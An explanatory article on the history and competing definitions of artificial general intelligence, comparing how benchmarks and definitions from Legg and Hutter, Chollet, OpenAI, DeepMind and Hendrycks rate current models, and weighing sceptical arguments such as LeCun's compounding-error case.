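# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, and the argument that it is not imminent

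## The term, the claim and the opposing view

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the idea of a machine that can learn, reason and solve problems as broadly as a human being can. OpenAI and other large companies aim to build one. People disagree about how close they are, partly because researchers and companies define the term in different ways.

Most of the definitions start by contrasting AGI with narrow AI, which is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference entry from the engineers' professional association, lists translation, predicting the structure of proteins, and playing games as examples. A system built for one of these tasks does it well but cannot apply what it has learned to other tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play bridge. A general system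 would learn new skills efficiently and apply knowledge from one setting in another.

How general an AI system is and how capable it is are separate questions. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict text), which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task. Superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive work, would be both very general and very capable. In everyday speech, people now often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, and official usage may add to the confusion. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A computer scientist argues against the change in Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name*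 (2026).

### Where the term came from

Gubrud (1997) used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud argued that machines able to build copies of themselves from molecules would set off an arms race, and that advanced AI could do so even without such machines. People limit industrial and military production, Gubrud wrote, because they tire, make mistakes and resist being sent to fight, and there had never been a general replacement for the human brain. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they can take over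 the work.

Few people seem to have noticed Gubrud's use of the term. It spread from a second coinage, which Goertzel (2011) describes first-hand in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other options less. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years later, when someone pointed it out to him.

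The founders of AI wanted to build thinking machines. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the mainstream of the field moved away from that aim in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because it had proved so hard, and turned to special-purpose solutions to particular problems. Researchers who still held the original aim needed a new term to distinguish themselves, and for many of them AGI is simply the original AI with a "G" added. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people who talked about building real thinking machines were thought to be nutcases. About 40 researchers attended a first workshop in 2006, and a conference series and a journal followed within three years.

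The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the builders of systems like Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for something else, the thesis (which John Searle named and attacked) that a machine behaving as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence" instead recalled the *g* factor, the common ability that psychologists take IQ tests to measure. Goertzel conceded that "general" is an overstatement, because any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

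Dictionaries disagree on when the term was first used. Merriam-Webster dates the first known use to 1989, eight years before Gubrud, but gives only the year and no source to check. Dictionary.com's entry for *artificial general intelligence* gives 2005–10, which is certainly too late. Goertzel asked readers of his account to send him any use earlier than 1997, and the account still lists none. Gubrud's paper is therefore the safest starting point, though an earlier use may well turn up.

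### How developers make present systems

Most current AI uses machine learning. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, explains it by comparison with older "expert systems", whose programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their rules as code. In machine learning, nobody writes the rules. A practitioner chooses a model, a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters, and an objective function, a formula that scores how well the model does on a body of examples with given parameter values. Training is the search for values that score well. The practitioner then tests the model on examples kept back from training, because the aim is a rule that works on new cases.

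In a large language model the structure is a neural network, a web of simple units that each combine several input numbers into an output and pass it on. The biggest have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Their first training task is to predict the next word (strictly the next token, a word or piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. Writing *p*(*xₜ* | *x₁*, …, *xₜ₋₁*) for the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next, training adjusts the parameters to make this sum small:

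−Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x₁*, …, *xₜ₋₁*)

Suppose the text runs "the capital of France is Paris" and the model, having seen the first five words, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. That position adds 1.39 to the sum (using natural logarithms). If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.69. Repeated over trillions of words, such adjustments favor grammar first, but they also favor anything else that helps predict the next word, including facts about France. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that text prediction is unlike other narrow tasks because a program that masters it acquires a good deal of knowledge about the world.

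After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions carried out well and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem, something scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. Scoring is easy for a checkable task, one whose result a computer can verify, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. For an essay or a business plan, developers have to rely on human ratings or on a second model that imitates them. Fast progress is therefore to be expected in mathematics and programming, but success there is a less certain guide to performance on work that a computer cannot verify.

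The last ingredient is ordinary software called a harness. A language model by itself takes in text (or images) and puts out text. To make it an agent, which acts over many steps towards a goal, engineers add a harness that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of available actions. If the model replies with a command to run a program or open a web page, the harness carries it out, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step, perhaps hundreds of times. An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the same model can do better or worse in a different harness. The model's parameters normally don't change while the agent works. The model can use the information in its current input, and the harness can save notes for later, but the model does not improve with practice as a new employee does.

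### What "AGI is not imminent" can mean

The plainest reading of the claim is that no existing system is AGI, which several people now deny. Musser reports that when OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, it said AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that AGI existed, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better, whereas today's machines need vast amounts of data from the internet. Goertzel finds that Astra speeds up his work but does nothing he could not do himself and lacks a creative spark. These people disagree mainly about the standard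 for AGI rather than about what the systems can do, and Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* notes that there is no universally accepted test that could settle which standard to use.

A sceptic may mean instead that present methods do not lead to AGI, however much data and computing power companies put into them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied this in a 2025 blog post, writing "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (quoted in TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI*, 2026). Wang, on the other side, complains that many people equate AGI with language models and do not know about other approaches, such as designs that start from logical reasoning or from a theory of how the parts of a mind fit together. Anyone who claims that present methods do not lead to AGI needs to say which methods the claim covers. Otherwise, if engineers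 gave a language model the ability to learn on the job and it then became an AGI, both camps could say they had been right, the sceptics because the old methods had needed an addition and their opponents because most of those methods were still in use.

The sceptic may instead mean that AGI will not arrive within a stated number of years. This claim means little without the number, because "not within two years" and "not within fifty" require very different evidence, and a person could sensibly accept the first and reject the second. Altman predicted in September 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, so he rejects any version of the claim that extends past that year.

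The three readings are mostly independent. If a company is two years away from AGI and needs only more computing power, then AGI is not here, but present methods do lead to it and it is coming soon. This was roughly Altman's position in 2025. If language models are a dead end but somebody finds a better design next spring that soon leads to AGI, the sceptic about methods is right and a sceptic who said "not within ten years" is wrong. The sceptic about methods could be right even if AGI were already here, provided a different kind of system had got there first. If present methods work but need more chips and electricity than anyone can supply before 2050, the sceptic about dates is right and the sceptic about methods is wrong. However, anyone who says that AGI will not arrive within ten years is also saying that it is not here now, as long as the definition stays the same.

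None of this implies that AGI is impossible. A person can hold all three views and expect it in 2100. Wang lists impossibility as a separate doubt about the field, along with the more radical objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik takes the latter position in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, where she calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Her reason is that there can be trade-offs between cognitive abilities. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, which makes them poor long-term planners, and she expects similar trade-offs in machines. This is an argument against a mind that is equally good at everything, but a much weaker one against AGI as most people use the term, because humans have the same trade-offs and AGI has only to match their breadth.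 Wang and Goertzel, for example, describe intelligence as a general-purpose capability not tied to any narrow set of problems, which is compatible with being bad at some of them. Some theorists do set a higher standard, and Wang also lists a definition of AGI as a system that can solve every computable problem, which critics call unrealistic.

### The White House report of 2016

The US government endorsed the sceptical claim in October 2016. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, described general AI as a "notional" future system whose behaviour would be at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that such a system was at least decades away. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer,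 Megan Smith, were more exact, calling broadly applicable intelligence at the human level "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before October 2036. The word "consensus" was a little strong, since a footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away.

The Council had two main reasons. First, it argued that narrow AI was a collection of separate problems, each solved with some general tools and some algorithms made for the purpose, so no one solution contained anything to generalise, and that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had made little headway. Second, the field had a record of excessive optimism. In 1957, for example, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat humans at chess within ten years, but it took 40. The Council warned against seeing a machine perform one task and assuming it had a much broader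 range of abilities.

The argument about methods was a fair description of AI in 2016, when a translation program and a chess program had little in common, but it is now out of date. A single language model can translate, write code and answer questions about law, without anyone having devised a special algorithm for each task. This removes the Council's main ground for thinking that nothing then in view could lead to AGI, though it does not show that language models will. The warning about extrapolating from one task is still logically sound, but it has less force against a system that performs thousands of them. Against the record of failed predictions, the same report includes a case in which the pace of progress surprised the experts. On a well-known image-recognition test, the best error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for humans.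 The 20-year forecast still has almost ten years left.

### The opposing view

The opposing argument is that AI might pass human level quickly, since that level is not a natural stopping place. A machine as able as its designers could build a better machine, which would be better still at building the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and the mathematician I. J. Good had the idea in the 1960s. In 1997 Gubrud explained why a machine that merely equalled a person would have the advantage. It would not tire or get distracted, it would have direct access to fast calculation and stores of facts, its electronic parts would pass signals a million times faster than neurons, and its owners could copy it without waiting 20 years for each copy to grow up and be educated. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", Gubrud concluded, and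 he thought machines would probably never pause at human equivalence. If the argument about self-improvement is right, a forecast that puts AGI decades away could suddenly prove wrong, because a system would only have to match people at AI research to start the process. The National Science and Technology Council doubted that argument. It considered such explosive growth far from certain to be likely or even possible, and thought machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after overtaking ours.

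## Competing definitions and what each says about today's systems

For the self-improvement argument to apply, a machine only has to match people at AI research. Definitions of AGI set other conditions, and these differ so much that whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which definition is used. Of the five main families of definitions, two come from researchers who wanted to define intelligence itself, and three come from organisations with a practical interest in knowing how close AGI is.

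### Universal intelligence

Some years after suggesting the name AGI to Goertzel, Shane Legg published a mathematical definition of intelligence with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and extracted a common idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns it into a number:

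Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent π is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule for answering each action with an observation and a reward. Chess is an environment, and so is a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. E contains every such environment that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

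The weighting applies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that reason like this person to score higher on average.

Suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 10. An agent that collects half the reward in each scores 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 × 1/1,024, or about 0.063. A specialist that collects all the reward in the complicated environment and none in the simple one scores only 0.001. Deep Blue is like this specialist, and Legg and Hutter rate it very low because chess takes many bits to describe and the machine could do nothing else. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player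 if the rules changed. However, a specialist in the simple environment would score 0.125 and beat the generalist. With infinitely many environments, a generalist has many more places to earn reward, but the simple ones still weigh heavily. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters for AGI because a busy hospital would take an enormous number of bits to describe, so skill at running one would hardly affect the score.

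Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, partly because the set E is infinite but mainly because K is uncomputable. The length of any program that describes an environment is an upper limit on that environment's K. Proving that no shorter program would work requires knowing what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs might run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure only asymptotically computable and concede that it is hard to turn into a practical test. K also depends on the choice of programming language (strictly, of a reference machine). Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but 20 bits are enough to change a weight a millionfold. The formula also only ranks agents,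 so somebody would have to decide separately how high a score counts as AGI.

### Efficiency at acquiring skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the data or practice it gets. Generalising is harder the more the tasks differ from what the priors and experience prepared the system for. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at a new game, one after a thousand rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. A developer with unlimited data can produce a highly skilled program that can hardly generalise at all, so Chollet treats skill as merely the output of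 intelligence and considers performance the wrong thing to measure.

Chollet also thinks that researchers should compare a general AI with humans and give it roughly the knowledge that humans start with. His ARC-AGI tests apply this idea through puzzles that people find easy and that a program cannot solve by memorising answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that developers can't easily satisfy Chollet's definition by adding training data. It also warns that the tests may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word.

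Chollet's definition has another gap as a definition of AGI, because a system can learn efficiently without yet having the skills to do a job. A bright six-year-old, for example, learns very efficiently but cannot do accounting. Gubrud's AGI was a machine that could take over human work, so it must already have acquired those skills.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, divides this into two conditions: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must work without a person directing every step.

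In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) see merit in the definition because it ignores how a system works inside and because economic value gives people something to measure. But they doubt that economic value covers all of intelligence. They also object that a system has to be in use before it produces any value, so laws or public unease could keep a capable machine from counting as AGI. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The standard also changes as machines take over tasks, because the price of those tasks falls and people turn to other work, which then makes up more of the total value.

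"Most" could refer to occupations, tasks or the total wage bill. The charter doesn't specify whether physical labour counts, though Morris and colleagues infer that it probably doesn't, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. No individual meets the standard on any of these readings, because nobody outperforms other people at most kinds of work. A machine could therefore match the most capable person alive and still fall short of the definition.

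### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, examined nine existing definitions before proposing their own. They wanted to judge what a system can do and leave aside whether it thinks like a human being or is conscious. They also wanted to rate generality and performance separately, and to mark stages along the way instead of a single finish line. The result is a grid. A system is either narrow or general, where "general" means competent at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its performance then falls into one of five levels above "No AI":

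| Level | Performance | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None |

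A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. "Skilled adults" are people who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing would compare the system only with people literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's charter definition at the Virtuoso level and say that the Competent level best fits many earlier ideas of AGI. Two people who agree about everything a system can do can therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because one means Competent and the other means Virtuoso.

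Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks for their grid or fix the share of them that a system must pass, though they expected that share to be very high. They wrote that finding several tasks that people can typically do but a system cannot is enough to show that the system has not reached a level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), use five levels of generality, one of which requires an agent to operate in most human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that Morris and colleagues allow only two degrees of generality. The objection is fair for today's models, which are much more general than Deep Blue but may not be as general as a person.

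Google DeepMind addressed the missing test in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. They would then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a large sample of people, and plot where the system falls in the human range on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, while one below the median on any of them would probably struggle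 in some.

The human sample has changed since 2023. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative group of adults who have finished secondary school. On a test of statistical reasoning, for example, the older standard would compare the machine with people who know statistics, while the newer one would compare it with people who mostly never studied the subject. This makes the median easier to reach. The difficulty of the whole test is still unknown, because Burnell and colleagues plot only hypothetical systems and find large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

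### Ten domains from the psychology of intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores real models. The paper's 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. It defines an AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To measure this, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Ten broad abilities each make up 10 percent of the score, and a system that reaches 100 percent is an AGI.

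| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Those three account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. The memory storage tests cover tasks an ordinary colleague can do, such as remembering the name of someone they met yesterday or using a new format agreed earlier in the week. The retrieval tests cover recalling stored knowledge fluently and not making things up, and both models scored zero on the second.

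Because the total is a simple sum, a system with a zero in memory storage and perfect scores elsewhere would get 90 percent, despite forgetting every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly this example, call the condition a form of "amnesia" and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which fits badly with a sum. If memory storage carried 30 percent of the weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 percent. Multiplying the ten scores together would give it zero. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weightings could be reasonable, so the total is a rough summary and a poor measure of how far a system is from AGI. A rise from 27 to 57 in two years does not imply that the remaining 43 points will take three more years.

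Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he kept an above-average IQ. Few people would deny that he was intelligent, yet he could not have held an ordinary office job. A score of zero in memory storage is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that a machine can replace workers than against the claim that it has general intelligence.

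The website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year.

### One model under all five definitions

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how far the verdicts can diverge.

Universal intelligence can't be used to decide whether today's systems are AGI, because nobody can compute the score and there is no threshold score for AGI. Astra would rank far above Deep Blue, since it can surely earn reward in many more environments.

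Whether Astra meets Chollet's definition depends on when one starts counting its experience. Business Standard reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that kept its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7 percent without one. The higher score suggests that Astra learns such games about as efficiently as people do, if only experience during the game counts. But Astra's training took far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Chollet's definition requires an evaluator to take account of that experience, so on a strict reading Astra still falls short.

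On the published figures, Astra has not met the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to work largely by itself and to do better than people at most work of economic value. Astra is more autonomous than OpenAI's earlier models and can fill in forms, build a website or install software when given a goal. Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3 percent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on one that tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. These scores do not compare Astra with human workers, who would also fail some of the tasks, but they give no reason to think that it outperforms people at most paid work.

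The DeepMind grid sets a lower bar. Astra has a reasonable claim to be a Competent AGI, which only has to match a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, because a large share of those tasks is written work at which the best models excel. A critic can reply with a list of ordinary failures. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Several such failures would count against the claim under Morris and colleagues' own rule. There is no published profile of Astra on the ten faculties of 2026.

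Astra probably fails Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. If its parameters stay fixed while people use it, and a grader gives it no credit for memory storage, it can score at most 90 percent. A harness can save notes, though, and good notes could help a model answer several of the memory questions. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they hide the weakness. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools, so they could score the same system's memory differently. They concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

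### The exchange in Nature

In early 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in Nature that AGI had already arrived. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin and David Danks work on data science, and Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they first argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or competence at every kind of task, since no person has either, and that it need not resemble human thinking or exceed it. They answered the objection that language models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories, and the objection that models lack bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on his being able to move.

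Chen and colleagues then weigh the evidence in three tiers, as they say we do when judging other people. The first is basic literacy and conversation. In one version of the Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because almost no humans achieve it. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

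Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar case in 2023 but relied more heavily on breadth. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough, because a model that attempts mathematics and often gets it wrong does not yet perform well enough to count. They placed that year's models at the "Emerging" level. Chen and colleagues address this objection with their second tier, which also requires depth.

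In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing good approximations of intelligence with intelligence. Pigeons trained to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models often agreed with human judges about the reliability of news sources, but gave confident verdicts where the humans withheld judgment for lack of evidence. They also say that models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set those tasks and correct the results.

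Quattrociocchi and colleagues' most original charge is that Chen and colleagues have weakened the definition of AGI. They write that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that commercial interests later recast it in terms of benchmarks and economic value. But the earliest known definition, Gubrud's, described machines that could replace people in industrial and military operations, which is closer to OpenAI's charter than to anything in psychology. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also complain that definitions based on behaviour ignore mechanisms, yet they cite Legg and Hutter for the original standard, and that definition is entirely about behaviour and places no limits on an agent's internal workings.

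Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that a different mechanism can produce the same answers on one test and different answers elsewhere. But that difference will show in behaviour when somebody changes the test, as it did with the news sources. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which behaviour matters. Chen and colleagues judge models by the range and difficulty of what they can do, while their critics judge them by how reliably they handle unfamiliar tasks. Some of the critics' other evidence is weaker. They cite estimates that AI will add little to productivity over ten years, but those estimates depend on adoption as well as ability. Their list of shortcomings describes the models of early 2026, and agents have since become better at long tasks. The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a simpler complaint, that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence",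 an ordinary phrase, to "AGI", a technical term. The switch matters if one thinks that an AGI must be able to hold down a job, because a model could be generally intelligent and still be unable to do that.

### The "AGI era"

The companies' statements about Astra were vaguer. At a press briefing on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day look back at Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Some coverage dropped the hedge, including Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim that Astra was AGI. Brockman later made a claim that is nearly impossible to check because it fits any of three models. He wrote that the AGI era was beginning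 whether one dated it from "this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Shortly before the briefing, Sam Altman had told a podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". He also called it a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring that AGI had been reached would have no significance. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days after the launch that "AGI has arrived". Business Today reports that Marcus complained that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. By Marcus's count, Astra meets one or two of the ten points in his own definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test that Brockman had boasted about, called Astra meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI.

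*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The trigger was in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its long-standing investor, under which reaching AGI would have affected what OpenAI paid Microsoft. The two companies had reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit-based definitions because narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the agreement so that the payments no longer depended on AGI, which meant Brockman could welcome the AGI era five months later without starting a dispute over money.

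### A slogan or a milestone

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna hold that the term mainly serves the people who promote it. The September statements are good evidence for their view. Huang also used his post to advertise the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors used to train Astra and the 400,000 still to come (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He had recently called the term effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh suggested that it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

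Bender and Hanna's charge goes too far as an account of the whole term. Gubrud used the term in a warning about war, and the researchers who adopted it in the 2000s were an unfashionable minority. Critics also find it useful. Marcus helped write a definition under which OpenAI's best model of 2025 scored 57 percent, and Google DeepMind published a scale on which its own chatbots reached only the lowest general level. Outsiders can use a published definition with a test to contradict a company. Bender and Hanna's charge fits best when a company announces AGI without offering such a definition.

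The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and which soon changed the world. They say AGI's arrival would not be obvious or have such immediate effects. They see no level of capability that matters much more than the level just below it. Even a very capable system changes the economy only as companies develop products, retrain their staff and reorganise, which took decades with electricity and computers. A company's announcement that it has built AGI therefore gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

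The launch of Astra was a small test of this view, and the result mostly supported it. OpenAI restricted the model because of its skill at hacking, and whether it was an AGI made no difference to the decision. Astra was the first model to cross the Critical threshold in the company's safety framework, which is for models that can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by themselves. OpenAI limited its most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. The old Microsoft agreement is a counterexample, since AGI was a milestone for two very large businesses for as long as they agreed to treat it as one. The three months since the launch are also far too short to test a prediction about decades.

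Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest when applied to AI research, because a company that uses its own system to build the next one does not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input, and they allow that it could arrive before or after AGI. Even a machine that scored zero for long-term memory might conceivably do this by keeping good notes. The automation of AI research could therefore turn out to be a milestone even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AGI is not.

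## Theoretical arguments that present methods fall short

Test scores describe models that companies have already built, so anyone who claims that present methods will never lead to AGI must explain why larger and better-trained models of the same kind would fail too. Sceptics give four main reasons: small errors accumulate over a long answer, human-like behaviour is mathematically too hard to learn from examples, a model stops learning when its training ends, and each further improvement requires far more resources than the last.

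### Compounding errors

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and its earlier tokens, mistakes included, become part of the input for the next one. Researchers call such a model autoregressive. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that this design is fatal. Suppose each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent of one another and nothing later can undo them, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

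P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per token, the probability that a 1,000-token answer is correct is about 0.004 percent, or one in 23,000. Better training can reduce the error rate, but as long as it is above zero, the probability still approaches zero as answers get longer. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a seminar at New York University in September 2025 that autoregressive language models were "doomed" and that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

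The formula has a plausible mechanism behind it. A model commenting on a chess game may write that White has lost her queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain that mistake, so the model has seen few examples of how such a text should continue, and it may carry on as if the queen were gone. Each new mistake takes the text further from anything in the training data. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* accepts that this drift happens but argues that a text can be unlike the training data and still be coherent and true.

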